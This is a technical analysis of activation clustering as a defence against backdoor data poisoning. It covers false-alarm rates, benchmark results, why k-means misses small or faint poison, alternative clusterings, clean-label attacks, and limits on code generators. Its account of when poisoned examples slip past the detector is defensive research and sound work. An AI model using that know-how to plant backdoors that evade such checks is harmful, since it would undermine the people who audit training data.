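A rule that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 1,000 classes can flag only about one clean class in 20,000. No test of activation clustering has covered enough clean classes to measure a rate that low. The classes in a real dataset share one network, so their false alarms may not be independent. This doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, which is the number of classes times the false-alarm rate per class, or 40 for 1,000 classes at a rate of 4%.

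If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one in 100 ten-class datasets contains a poisoned class, and the detector always flags that class. At a 4% false-alarm rate per class, about 33 of the 99 clean datasets would also produce an alarm. Only about 3% of the flagged datasets would be poisoned, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but not yet to delete data.

### Calibrating with trusted data

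Chen and colleagues recommend setting the silhouette cut-off from trusted data. A defender who does this has to use the same network, layer and number of components as in the real test, because these choices can matter a lot, as Hammoud and Ghanem's scores show. Calibration would have prevented the false alarms on their networks by showing that clean classes score 0.31 to 0.36. But the cut-off would then have been around 0.36, and the test would have missed all three poisoned classes.

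Without trusted data, a defender can compare the classes with each other. If an attacker has poisoned only one or two classes, most scores come from clean classes and show what is normal. This comparison also fails on Hammoud and Ghanem's networks, where the poisoned class is no different from the rest.

The CCA-UD paper tried to calibrate the size limit on digits, using 100 trusted examples per class. It chose the limit that came closest to flagging 5% of the trusted examples on average. With that limit, activation clustering often flagged no clean training examples, but it also missed poison. When 36% of the target class was poisoned with a small square trigger, k-means separated the poison almost perfectly, but the poisoned cluster was larger than the limit, so the rule flagged nothing. The paper concludes that no single limit works for every amount of poison.

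A 5% false-positive target is hard to hit with a limit on cluster size, because the rule flags a whole cluster or nothing. In a ten-class dataset, each clean class with a flagged cluster adds three or four percentage points to the average false-positive rate. The trusted set's hundred examples per class may also split less evenly than the training set's several thousand, so a limit that suits the trusted set may not suit the training set.

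### Repeating the training run

A defender can train the network several times with different seeds and act only on classes that the detector flags repeatedly. In Tamang's experiment, the false alarms appeared in only two of five runs, while the detector found most of the poison in every run at dataset poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. If false alarms were independent between runs and each class had a 4% chance of one, requiring a flag in both of two runs would reduce that chance to 0.16% per class. For ten clean classes, the chance of any false alarm would fall from 34% to 1.6%.

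False alarms are unlikely to be independent across training seeds. If a clean class contains a distinct subgroup, many networks will probably separate it, and the false alarm will recur across seeds. Each repetition also requires a full training run. Rerunning k-means on the saved activations takes far less computation and shows whether the split depends on the starting centres, but not whether another network would have separated the same examples.

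### Retraining as a second check

The 35% size limit wrongly flagged two of the classes from 2018, and the retraining test cleared both. With 100 clean classes, testing each flagged class separately would take about four extra retraining runs at a false-alarm rate of 4%, or 20 at a rate of 20%.

The retraining test does not always correct the size rule's false alarms, because the more a clean subgroup differs from the rest of its class, the more likely it is to fail both. For example, if k-means puts all the traffic-light warnings in one cluster and the defender removes it, the new network is trained without any traffic-light warnings and might classify most of them as another kind of sign. The ExRe score would then fall below 1, and the test would confirm the false alarm.

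In this case, a person who looked at the flagged pictures would see ordinary warning signs with the correct label and could dismiss the alarm. But at a 4% false-alarm rate, a defender with 1,000 clean classes would have about 40 harmless clusters to check.

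## How well does it find mislabelled poison in experiments?

Results vary widely between experiments. In the 2018 tests, k-means separated almost every poisoned example from the clean ones. In a later benchmark on photographs, the backdoor usually still worked after activation clustering and retraining.

The 2018 detection scores measure only the split into two clusters, while the benchmark tests the whole defence, including the rule that picks a cluster to delete. The benchmark reports only how the retrained network behaves.

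### The 2018 detection scores

Chen and colleagues knew which examples they had poisoned, so they could count the examples that k-means put in the wrong cluster. These are their results for ordinary classes with poison from a single source class.

| Data | Trigger | Poison | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Inverted pixels in the bottom-right corner | 10% | 99.97% | 99.96% |
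| LISA traffic signs | Square like a Post-it note | 15% and 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | Signature at the end of the review | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The digit classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns, and two fully connected layers. K-means made no mistakes on five of the ten digits. Its worst result was 99.89% accuracy on the class labelled 0, about seven errors in roughly 6,500 pictures. Chen and colleagues report nearly identical results with 15% and 33% poison.

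The F1 scores for the digits are slightly too high for the stated amount of poison. If 10% of a class is poisoned and 0.11% of its pictures are in the wrong cluster, the F1 score should be about 99.45%, but the paper gives 99.83% for the class labelled 0. That score would fit a class that is about a third poisoned, so it may come from the 33% experiment. The difference is too small to change the conclusion.

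Chen and colleagues cut the traffic signs out of video frames, shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels and sorted them into five classes: restrictions, speed limits, stop signs, warnings and yield signs. They give the amount of poison in the 100% result as 15% and 33% "of the stop sign class", which is the source class. In their later cluster tests, and in the footnote where they report that no backdoor took hold at 10% or less, they give it as a percentage of the target class. Percentages of the source and target classes are comparable only if the two classes are about the same size.

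The footnote also limits the traffic-sign result, because Chen and colleagues report no detection scores for the poison levels at which the network failed to learn the backdoor.

The film-review classifier was also a small convolutional network. Chen and colleagues added the signature to 10% of the positive reviews, relabelled them as negative and put them in the training set. The poison made up 9.1% of the enlarged negative class. They called this work on text an initial exploration.

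All three experiments used a fixed trigger that a person could easily see or read, and the networks and pictures were simple by later standards. The paper doesn't report how much the scores varied between training runs.

### A harder test on photographs

The BackdoorBench library comes from a 2022 paper, *BackdoorBench*, in which Wu, Chen and colleagues tested eight attacks against nine defences on four image datasets, with five types of network and dataset poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Activation clustering accounts for 800 of their 8,000 evaluations.

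For activation clustering, they reduced the activations to ten dimensions, treated the smaller cluster as poison, deleted it and trained a network from scratch. They kept each defence's settings fixed throughout because they thought a defender would have no good way to tune them. The results therefore apply to one version of activation clustering, which omits the retraining test that Chen and colleagues preferred.

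Four of the eight attacks use mislabelled poison and leave the training process alone, as in Chen and colleagues' threat model. Their triggers differ:

- BadNets puts a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner.
- Blended mixes a faint cartoon picture into the whole image.
- Low Frequency adds a smooth pattern without sharp edges.
- SSBA gives each image its own faint pattern.

Two of the others use clean-label poison, and the last two require control over training.

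*Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* gives full results on CIFAR-10, with airplanes as the target class. The table shows results for the four attacks that use mislabelled poison, tested on PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18.

| Attack | Dataset poisoning rate | Test accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5% | 92.6% → 90.3% | 88.7% → 75.6% |
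| BadNets | 10% | 91.3% → 88.8% | 95.0% → 86.2% |
| Blended | 5% | 93.7% → 91.5% | 99.6% → 98.9% |
| Blended | 10% | 93.5% → 88.5% | 99.9% → 99.7% |
| Low Frequency | 5% | 93.4% → 89.0% | 98.0% → 95.1% |
| Low Frequency | 10% | 93.2% → 88.9% | 99.3% → 98.1% |
| SSBA | 5% | 93.3% → 88.5% | 94.9% → 92.6% |
| SSBA | 10% | 92.9% → 90.0% | 97.9% → 96.2% |

The defence left a working backdoor in all eight cases. It did best against BadNets, the attack most like the ones in the 2018 experiments, but the retrained network still misclassified at least three-quarters of the triggered pictures. Against the other three attacks, the success rate fell by less than three percentage points. Test accuracy fell by two to five points.

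A longer version of the benchmark, also called *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gives each defence a single score. The formula adds 1 to the fall in attack success rate, subtracts the fall in test accuracy and divides by 2, so a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Applied to the table above, it gives activation clustering 0.55 and 0.53 against BadNets. The other six cases score 0.48 or 0.49, which means that deleting the flagged pictures was slightly worse by this measure than leaving them in.

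Random variation between runs probably doesn't explain these results. Wu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 evaluations on this network with five random seeds and found mostly small differences. The exceptions they discuss involve defences other than activation clustering.

### Did the clustering fail, or the flagging rule?

If the attack success rate is high after retraining, k-means may have mixed the poisoned pictures with the clean ones, or it may have separated them and the rule deleted the wrong cluster. Wu and colleagues do not report true-positive or false-positive rates for activation clustering, but their other figures help show which of these happened.

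At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, about a third of the target class is poisoned. If k-means had perfectly separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones, the smaller cluster would have held all the poison. The rule would have deleted that cluster, and the attack success rate should have fallen to about 1%. The rate stayed above 75% for all four attacks, so k-means must have left poison in the larger cluster.

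At 10% poisoning, the class is about half poison, so a perfect split would give two clusters of nearly equal size, and the rule could delete either one. Deleting the poison would remove the backdoor. If the rule deleted the clean airplanes instead, the new network would learn "airplane" only from triggered pictures of other things. It would then misclassify most ordinary airplanes, and test accuracy would fall by about nine points. On PreAct-ResNet18, the backdoor survived but accuracy fell by at most five points, which fits neither outcome. K-means probably produced mixed clusters here too.

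The flagging rule would have failed on the benchmark's other datasets even with perfect clustering. A dataset with more classes has fewer clean examples per class, so the same overall poisoning rate makes poison a much larger share of the target class. The table gives this share for each dataset, assuming the poison comes from other classes and the target class is average in size.

| Dataset poisoning rate | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | GTSRB, 43 classes | CIFAR-100, 100 classes | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes |
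|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% | 33% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 30% | 50% | 67% |
| 5% | 33% | 68% | 83% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% | 81% | 91% | 95% |

Poison makes up less than half of the target class in only ten of the twenty combinations. In seven others it is the majority, so with a perfect split the rule would delete the clean examples and keep the poison. These seven cases violate Chen and colleagues' assumption that an attacker could not poison more than half of a class.

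This makes some of the benchmark's comparisons hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues report that activation clustering's results change relatively little between datasets at a 5% poisoning rate. But at that rate, CIFAR-10 is the only one of the four datasets where the smaller cluster could be the poison, so the other three results are weak evidence about whether k-means can separate poisoned from clean examples.

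Wu and colleagues did take class size into account in a separate test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They limited the poisoning rate to 0.1% so that the poison would not greatly outnumber the target class's clean examples. But they used this test to measure attacks and did not run activation clustering.

### How much of the poison did it catch?

The attack success rates may understate how much poison the defence caught, because a backdoor can still work when only a little poison remains. The supplement also gives attack success rates for undefended networks at lower poisoning rates, which allow a rough estimate of how much remained.

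| Dataset poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 56.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 50.1% | 93.3% | 35.7% |
| 1% | 74.7% | 94.9% | 73.4% |
| 5% | 88.7% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

After activation clustering, the BadNets attack with 5% poison succeeded 75.6% of the time, about as often as an undefended attack with 1% poison. The poison left from the original 2,500 pictures therefore had about the same effect as 500 poisoned pictures. On this estimate, the defence removed about four-fifths of the poison, but the backdoor still worked.

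With SSBA at 5% poisoning, the attack success rate after the defence was 92.6%. This is much closer to the undefended rate at 5% than to the undefended rate at 1%, so the defence probably caught far less of this poison.

The Blended attack is harder to judge because it needs so little poison. Removing 90% of the poison from a 5% attack would leave 0.5%, which is enough for a success rate of about 93%. The measured rate of 98.9% suggests that more than 1% was left, but at these levels a small difference in success rate corresponds to a large difference in the amount of poison.

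These estimates are rough because the defence also deletes clean pictures, which changes the proportion of poison in what remains. A researcher should be able to get a direct measurement by downloading the poisoned datasets and trained networks that Wu and colleagues provide, clustering the activations, and counting the poisoned pictures in each cluster.

### Why did k-means do worse than in 2018?

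Wu and colleagues don't investigate why k-means left so much poison in the larger cluster. The experiments differ from those of 2018 in several ways, any of which could matter:

- The pictures are photographs, which vary more within a class than handwritten digits do.
- The poison comes from many source classes instead of one.
- The library's documentation describes PCA without mentioning any rescaling, while Chen and colleagues used ICA.
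- The network trained for 100 passes through the data, which may have pulled poisoned and clean examples together in the last layer.

Tamang's detector also used PCA and found most of the poison on CIFAR-10, which suggests that photographs alone are not the problem. Tamang used a smaller network, trained it for less time and took activations from an earlier layer, and each of these could have helped.

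Jebreel and colleagues tested activation clustering on new CIFAR-10 inputs instead of training data. It caught almost every triggered input but flagged 31% of the clean ones. If it had the same error rates on a training class that was one-third poison, 38% of the examples it deleted would be clean.

### Other networks lose more accuracy

The supplement repeats the 10% attacks on four other networks. These are averages over the four mislabelled attacks.

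| Network | Test accuracy, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18 | 92.7% → 89.1% | 98.0% → 95.1% |
| VGG-19 | 89.5% → 86.4% | 95.2% → 93.5% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 82.6% → 70.5% | 93.5% → 84.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 84.8% → 73.4% | 91.1% → 79.4% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 58.8% → 34.7% | 50.4% → 45.6% |

The attack success rate fell most on MobileNetV3 and DenseNet, largely because SSBA's rate dropped from about 85% to about 60% on both. But the defence also lowered these networks' accuracy by 11 or 12 points. On EfficientNet, BadNets and SSBA had largely failed to plant a backdoor even without the defence, and the defence made accuracy much worse.

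The lost accuracy suggests that the defence deleted many clean pictures, but Wu and colleagues don't report how many. If the software uses the "smaller" rule, which deletes the smaller cluster in every class, it would remove about 40% of the clean data when the clean classes split as they did in 2018. Networks that learn less efficiently from a small dataset would lose more accuracy.

Results for spectral signatures, Tran and colleagues' method, support this explanation. Wu and colleagues also retrained from scratch after using that method, and average accuracy fell by only about four points on both MobileNetV3 and DenseNet, so retraining alone doesn't explain the larger losses from activation clustering.

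For these two networks, the deleted cluster could also have been mostly clean airplanes. A loss of 11 or 12 points is large enough to allow this, so the argument that ruled it out for PreAct-ResNet18 doesn't apply.

### Could another defence find the same poison?

Some defences in the benchmark removed backdoors that activation clustering left behind. Many of them need trusted data, and Wu and colleagues gave those defences a clean sample equal to 5% of the training set. It is fairer to compare activation clustering with other methods that start only from the untrusted data. These are the attack success rates on PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poisoning rate.

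| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0% | 86.2% | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| Blended | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Low Frequency | 99.3% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 0.2% |
| SSBA | 97.9% | 96.2% | 90.5% | 0.0% |

Networks often learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, so early in training, Anti-Backdoor Learning picks out the 1% of examples that the network has learned best. It later trains the network to get those examples wrong, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class.

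Anti-Backdoor Learning needs to find only a few hundred poisoned examples, while a defence that deletes poison has to find nearly all of it. That could explain much of the difference in the table. At a 10% poisoning rate, Anti-Backdoor Learning can miss nine-tenths of the poison and still have 500 examples to work with. If activation clustering missed one-tenth, poison would still make up about 1% of the training set, which would be enough for most of these attacks to succeed.

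Anti-Backdoor Learning lowered test accuracy by 8 to 16 points in these four cases. At a 5% poisoning rate, it failed against the Low Frequency attack, with an attack success rate of 98.0% and a test accuracy of only 66.5%. At low poisoning rates, its results also varied widely between runs because the examples it picked out were often clean.

### Text and code

Wu and colleagues also attacked text classifiers, but the only defence they tested on them looks for out-of-place words. They therefore didn't check the perfect score that Chen and colleagues obtained on film reviews.

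Activation clustering can be applied to any classifier, including one that labels code as safe or vulnerable. It fits poorly with models that generate text or code, because their training examples have no class labels. A code generator, for example, learns to produce a program one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so there is no short list of classes in which to look for two groups.

One workaround is to treat the entire dataset as a single class, but this loses the main advantage of clustering by class, which is that poison is more concentrated in the target class. On CIFAR-10, for example, poison that makes up 1% of the dataset makes up 9% of the target class. In a single group, the gap between poisoned and clean examples would add about one-eighth as much variance, so PCA would be more likely to discard it. K-means would also have far more natural variation to split on, and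 might separate shell commands from Python functions or long programs from short ones.

Grouping examples by their next token would leave many groups with too few examples to cluster, because a model may have tens of thousands of possible tokens. One program would also appear in many groups, because it contains hundreds of tokens.

A generative model also produces a separate list of activations for every token, and the defender has to choose one or combine them. If a trigger changes the activations at only one of 100 tokens, averaging over all of them shrinks the difference by a factor of 100. Using only the last token's activations avoids this dilution, but they may carry little information about the trigger.

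The tests that judge the clusters are also harder to apply to code generators. Exclusionary reclassification needs a label to compare with the new model's answer. A code generator can write a correct program in many ways, so its output will often differ from the training example whether or not that example is poisoned. The defender would need some other way to compare the two programs, such as running both.

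Accuracy is especially misleading when little of the data is poisoned. Suppose 1% of a code dataset is poisoned, and the detector catches half the poison while flagging 3% of the clean examples. Its accuracy is 96.5%, but its F1 score is 0.22, because about six in seven flagged examples are clean. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* found the same pattern.

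## How much poison, and how distinct, must there be for the split to find it?

K-means separates the poison only if doing so lowers W, the total squared distance to the cluster means, by more than any other split would. It can nearly always lower W another way, by cutting the clean examples in half along the direction in which they vary most. The amount of poison the method needs therefore depends on how far the poisoned examples lie from the clean ones, relative to how much the class varies in other ways.

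### The separation condition

Three quantities decide the contest in an idealised class:

- e is the within-class poison share.
- d is the distance between the average activations of the clean and the poisoned examples.
- s is the standard deviation of the class in its widest other direction, at right angles to that gap. The activations follow a bell curve there.

Separating the poison lowers W by e(1 − e)d² per example, and cutting the bell curve in the middle lowers it by (2/π)s², or 0.64s². Separating the poison is the better split when

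e(1 − e)d² > (2/π)s², or d > 0.80s / √(e(1 − e)).

| Within-class poison share | Smallest distance d that favours the poison split | Dataset poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0s | 0.1% |
| 5% | 3.7s | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.7s | 1.1% |
| 33% | 1.7s | 5% |
| 50% | 1.6s | 10% |

The last column gives the dataset poisoning rate that produces each share. Raising the poisoned share of the class from 1% to 10% cuts the required distance to a third. Beyond about 33%, more poison has almost no effect on the required distance.

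In the BackdoorBench tests on CIFAR-10, k-means left poison in the larger cluster even when a third of the class was poisoned. If the calculation applies there, the split failed because the poisoned pictures lay less than about 1.7 spreads from the clean ones, not because there were too few of them.

Real classes can be harder than this one. If the wide direction comes from two tight subgroups of equal size, such as two kinds of warning sign, splitting them removes all of s² instead of 64% of it, which raises every limit in the table by a quarter.

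Above the limit, the poison split has the lowest W, but k-means may still miss it because the cut through the middle remains a stable stopping point until e(1 − e)d² exceeds s². At 10% poison, this means that when d is between 2.7s and 3.3s, k-means can settle on the wrong split if it starts near it. Running k-means from several starting positions and keeping the result with the lowest W solves this.

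### What rescaling changes

Rescaling all directions to equal variance, as standard ICA software does, removes the advantage of the wide direction. The poison now competes with its own group's spread. Let r be the standard deviation within each group along the line that joins their averages. The variance along that line is r² + e(1 − e)d², and separating the poison removes the second part of it. After rescaling, the poison split wins if that part is more than 64% of the total, which gives

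d > 1.32r / √(e(1 − e)).

The limit is 2.6r for a class that is half poison, 4.4r at 10% and 13.3r at 1%. If r were 0, as in the earlier example where every clean picture had one value and every poisoned picture another, the clustering would separate the poison at any share. When each group has some spread, small shares of poison are much harder to find than large ones.

These multiples are larger than the ones in the table, but they are multiples of a different spread. Rescaling makes the poison easier to find whenever s is more than about 1.7 times r, whatever the share. Such a difference is probably common in a class of photographs, where lighting or background may vary far more than anything related to the trigger.

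Rescaling cannot help if the reduction to ten numbers has already dropped the direction that separates the two groups. This is a particular risk when one group is small, because a gap of 13.3r adds only 1.75r² to the variance if that group is 1% of the examples.

### What k-means returns below the limit

Suppose a class has 5,000 clean examples and 50 poisoned ones, about 1%, at a distance of 5s. K-means splits the class across its widest direction into two clusters of about 2,525 examples each. If the poisoned examples vary in that direction as the clean ones do, each cluster contains about 25 of them.

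Each cluster holds half the class, so the size rule flags neither. The silhouette score is also close to that of a clean class, because the 50 poisoned examples barely affect the average.

The retraining test passes them too. Suppose the defender removes one cluster and trains a new network on the remaining data. The new network gives 2,250 of the removed cluster's 2,500 clean examples their label and assigns 75 to the most common other class. Even if it also assigns all 25 poisoned examples to that class, the ExRe score is 2,250 / 100 = 22.5, far above the threshold of 1.

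With those error rates on clean examples, the score falls below 1 only when at least about 47% of the removed cluster is poison from a single source class. If the poison comes equally from nine source classes, it must make up about 89% of the cluster. The test can confirm that a nearly pure cluster is poisoned but can't find poison in a mixed one. Chen and colleagues' near-perfect ExRe results came from clusters that k-means had already separated almost perfectly.

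### The limit on handwritten digits

In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni measured how activation clustering depends on the amount of poison. They trained a small network on MNIST, making each digit the target class in turn and poisoning it with relabelled examples of the other nine. The trigger was either a 3×3-pixel pattern or a horizontal ramp, a brightness change across the whole picture. Poison made up as much as 55% of the target class, and they counted only attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time.

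The table gives averages over the target digits. The true-positive rates depend on the size limit set from trusted data, while the AUC (area under the curve) covers all possible limits. The AUC is 1 if the method separates poisoned from clean examples perfectly, 0.5 if it does no better than chance, and 0 if it ranks them exactly backwards.

| Within-class poison share | True-positive rate, 3×3 pattern | AUC, 3×3 pattern | True-positive rate, ramp | AUC, ramp |
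|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9% | 0.628 | 9.0% | 0.593 |
| 9.6% | 39.5% | 0.757 | 40.0% | 0.786 |
| 13.4% | 79.2% | 0.958 | 79.8% | 0.962 |
| 18.6% | 99.4% | 0.997 | 99.2% | 0.995 |
| 25.8% | 99.3% | 0.997 | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| 35.9% | 0% | 0.998 | 0% | 0.999 |
| 55% | 0% | 0.001 | 0% | 0.002 |

With the 3×3 pattern at 2.5%, the method found nothing, and the AUC was 0.563.

The averages of roughly 10%, 40% and 80% probably mean that the rule caught nearly all the poison in one, four and eight of the ten target digits and none in the others, because it flags either a whole cluster or nothing. A separation limit should produce this pattern, since each digit has its own distance and spread, and digits pass the limit one after another as the poisoned share grows. If the distances don't change with the share, the calculation puts most of them between about 2 and 4 spreads.

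At 35.9% poison, the AUC is nearly 1, so the true-positive rate of 0% comes only from the size limit. At 55%, the clean examples are the minority, so the method scores them as more suspicious instead, almost without exception (AUC 0.001).

On digits with 10% poison, Chen and colleagues reported nearly 100% accuracy, while Guo, Tondi and Barni detected about 40% of the poison. The experiments differed in several ways. In Chen and colleagues' 2018 experiment, the poison for each digit came from one other digit, and every class was a target.

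The pattern was similar but less sharp on 16 classes of German traffic signs, with a trigger of faint vertical stripes. The AUC was 0.793 at a poison share of 5%, peaked at 0.958 at 18.6% and fell to 0.869 at 55%. A perfect split at 55% would have given an AUC near 0, so k-means must have left some of the poison among the clean signs. On CIFAR-10, with a 3×3 trigger, the AUC fell to 0.77 as the poison share decreased, while the AUCs of the four other defences compared stayed close to 1.

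### When the poison is half the class

Tamang's poisoned CIFAR-10 runs show a failure at the other end of the range. They used the same detector that raised false alarms on clean data in two of five runs. These results are averages over five runs at each rate.

| Dataset | Dataset poisoning rate | Within-class poison share | Attack success rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
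| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% |

At a poison share of 9%, the detector found most of the poison in every CIFAR-10 run, while Guo, Tondi and Barni's detector found about 40% on digits at nearly the same share. The amount of poison alone therefore does not determine the result. Neither does the difficulty of the images, since detection worked better on photographs, which are harder to classify than digits.

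When 10% of the dataset was poisoned, the detector flagged none of the 50,000 pictures in any run, although the backdoor worked almost every time. The likely cause is the detector's 35% size limit, since a correct split of 5,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned pictures would have produced two clusters of 50% each. At 5%, a perfect split gives a poisoned cluster of 33%, just under the limit.

Tamang could not confirm that k-means had separated the poison in the 10% runs, because the saved output recorded the flags but not the clusters. Two other results indirectly suggest that it had. In the chest X-ray runs, where the poisoned share was under the limit, the detector flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images in each run and no clean ones. In the digit runs at 55%, k-means separated the groups almost perfectly, and the detector failed only because it chose the wrong cluster.

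The spectral signature method failed in the same CIFAR-10 runs. Its AUC fell from 0.934 at a 1% poisoning rate to 0.545 at 10%. Tamang offers no explanation, but a simple possibility is that when half the class is poisoned, the two groups lie equally far from the class average on opposite sides, so a score based on that distance is the same for both. An AUC near 0.5 could result whether the groups were far apart or overlapped completely, so it doesn't show whether k-means had found the poison.

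### Faint triggers and narrow networks

The trigger and the network both affect d. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, tested activation clustering on CIFAR-10 with the smallest possible trigger, one fixed pixel made brighter. They reduced the activations to ten independent components, as in the 2018 paper, and concluded that the method works on MNIST and LISA but is not very effective against a trigger like this on harder images.

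The same three researchers, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, then ran a larger comparison in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They built 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 by pairing each of six faint patterns with pictures from one, three or nine source classes. Each attack used 500 to 600 poisoned pictures, roughly a tenth of the target class. They trained two versions of ResNet-18, a wide one with 512 filters in its last group of layers and a compact one with 64. To test the clustering by itself, they assumed that the defender already knew the target class.

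| Network | Average true-positive rate | Average false-positive rate | Attacks with under 1% of clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 91% | 5% | 14 of 18 |
| Compact | 72% | 31% | 2 of 18 |

The false-positive rate here is the share of the target class's clean pictures that end up in the deleted cluster. In the compact network, it was above 20% in the other 16 attacks. Xiang and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, and the poisoned and clean pictures were clearly separated only in the wide network. In the compact network they lay close together, and k-means mostly split the clean pictures by some natural difference within the class.

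In one attack on the compact network, the trigger was a barely visible chessboard pattern and the poison came from nine source classes. The smaller cluster mixed 23% of the poison with 41.7% of the clean pictures, or about 124 poisoned pictures with 2,085 clean ones. Deleting that cluster raised the poisoned share of the class from 10% to 12%, and the attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time after retraining.

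A nearly pure split can also leave a working backdoor. With the wide network, a cross-shaped pattern and nine source classes, k-means caught 92.6% of the poison and almost no clean pictures. About 40 poisoned pictures remained in a training set of about 50,000, and the attack still succeeded 55.4% of the time. With one source class, about 84 remained and the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time.

The number of source classes had no consistent effect. Poison drawn from nine source classes gave the cleanest splits in the wide network and the worst in the compact one. The choice of network mattered more, and the defender controls it, since they can cluster the activations of a wide network even if they plan to deploy a small model.

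However, a wide network did not make poisoned classes easier to detect. Its highest silhouette score for a clean class was 0.52, compared with the 0.11 that Chen and colleagues measured. Xiang and colleagues had to set the cut-off at 0.52 to avoid false alarms, which missed more than half of the 18 attacks.

Attackers can also reduce the distance between poisoned and clean activations. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation for its activation defence includes a caution about the method's limitations and a reference to a paper on them.

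### Replacing k-means with density-based clustering

Guo, Tondi and Barni blame k-means for the failures at small shares, since it works poorly when clusters have very unequal sizes. The separation condition gives the reason. A small group has little influence on W, however distinct it is. Their replacement, DBSCAN, ignores W and looks for crowded regions:

1. Count the points within a fixed radius of each point, including the point itself.
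2. Call a point a core point if the count reaches a minimum.
3. Join core points that lie within the radius of each other into one cluster, along with any other points within their reach.
4. Treat every point that no core point reaches as an outlier.

A group of 100 poisoned examples can then form a cluster beside 5,000 clean ones if a sparse region separates them. A class can also have more than two clusters, so the poison can form its own even when the clean examples contain a natural subgroup.

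On the digits with the 3×3 trigger, the full CCA-UD method caught 90.8% of the poison at a share of 2.5%, 98.9% at 5% and at least 99.9% from 9.6% to 55%. Activation clustering caught 0% at a share of 2.5%, 9.9% at 5% and 39.5% at 9.6%. Not all of the improvement comes from DBSCAN, because CCA-UD also uses a different test for poisoned clusters that does not depend on their size.

The replacement has several costs:

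- The defender has to choose the radius and the minimum count. Guo, Tondi and Barni used a radius of 0.8 and a minimum of 20 for every dataset, having found that these values worked best in their own experiments.
- Density is hard to measure in many dimensions, so they first reduced the activations to two numbers with UMAP, a method that, like t-SNE, tries to keep neighbouring points together.
- The test for poisoned clusters needs trusted data, which activation clustering does not.
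- The method deletes clean data. On the digits, they set it to flag about 5% of clean examples, which is 3,000 pictures in a training set of 60,000.

CCA-UD also counts outliers as poisoned. This helps when there are fewer than 20 poisoned examples, too few to form a cluster, but only if they lie away from the clean ones.

### Replacing k-means with Gaussian mixtures

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis proposed another replacement, cluster impurity, in 2019. It fits a Gaussian mixture to each class's activations without reducing their dimensions, so a small, tight group of poisoned examples can form its own component, one of the mixture's bell-shaped clouds. The method then blurs the pictures in each component and checks whether the network's answers change, as they should for poisoned pictures if blurring destroys the trigger.

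The number of components is chosen with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances closeness of fit against a penalty for every extra parameter. The penalty is a problem in wide networks because a component, counting its centre and full shape, has about 2,100 parameters in 64 dimensions and about 132,000 in 512. For a class of 5,500 pictures, adding a second component improves the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by at least about 1.7 per picture in 64 dimensions or about 103 per picture in 512.

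The experiments match this arithmetic. In the wide network, the criterion chose one component for every class, so cluster impurity detected none of the 18 attacks. It also detected none in tests with MobileNetV2 and DenseNet networks. In the compact network, it did much better than k-means. Against the chessboard pattern from nine source classes, for example, it found 96.5% of the poison and flagged no clean pictures.

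K-means did best with wide layers, where the poison was further from the clean examples, while Gaussian mixtures needed narrow layers, where a second component could satisfy the criterion. Cluster impurity also relies on blurring to disrupt the trigger. On the digits, Guo, Tondi and Barni measured its average AUC as 0.964 against the 3×3 pattern but 0.178 against the ramp, which survives blurring.

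In their 2020 paper, Xiang and colleagues stopped clustering. For every pair of classes, their method searches for a small change to the pictures that makes the network classify pictures from one class as the other. If one pair needs an unusually small change, the method treats that change as the trigger, subtracts it from every picture in the suspected target class and deletes those whose predicted class changes. After retraining, none of the 18 attacks succeeded more than 4.9% of the time with either network. The search assumes the trigger is a faint pattern added to the picture, so these results do not cover visible objects such as a sticker on a stop sign.

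## Why does it fail on clean-label attacks?

Clean-label poison is made from examples of the target class, so its label is correct. K-means therefore has more trouble separating it from the clean examples, which have the same kind of content. Even when k-means does separate it, the poisoned cluster usually passes the retraining test as clean because its labels are correct.

### The poison has the right content

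Mislabelled poison differs from the clean examples in its class because it has both the trigger and the features of its source class, whereas clean-label poison differs only in having the trigger. In the three-neuron network, where the neurons respond to speed-limit features, stop-sign features and the yellow square, a clean-label attacker would put the square on real speed-limit signs.

| Example labelled "speed limit" | Activations | Distance from an ordinary speed-limit sign |
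|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with square (mislabelled) | (0, 10, 10) | 17.3 |
| Speed-limit sign with square (clean-label) | (10, 0, 10) | 10 |

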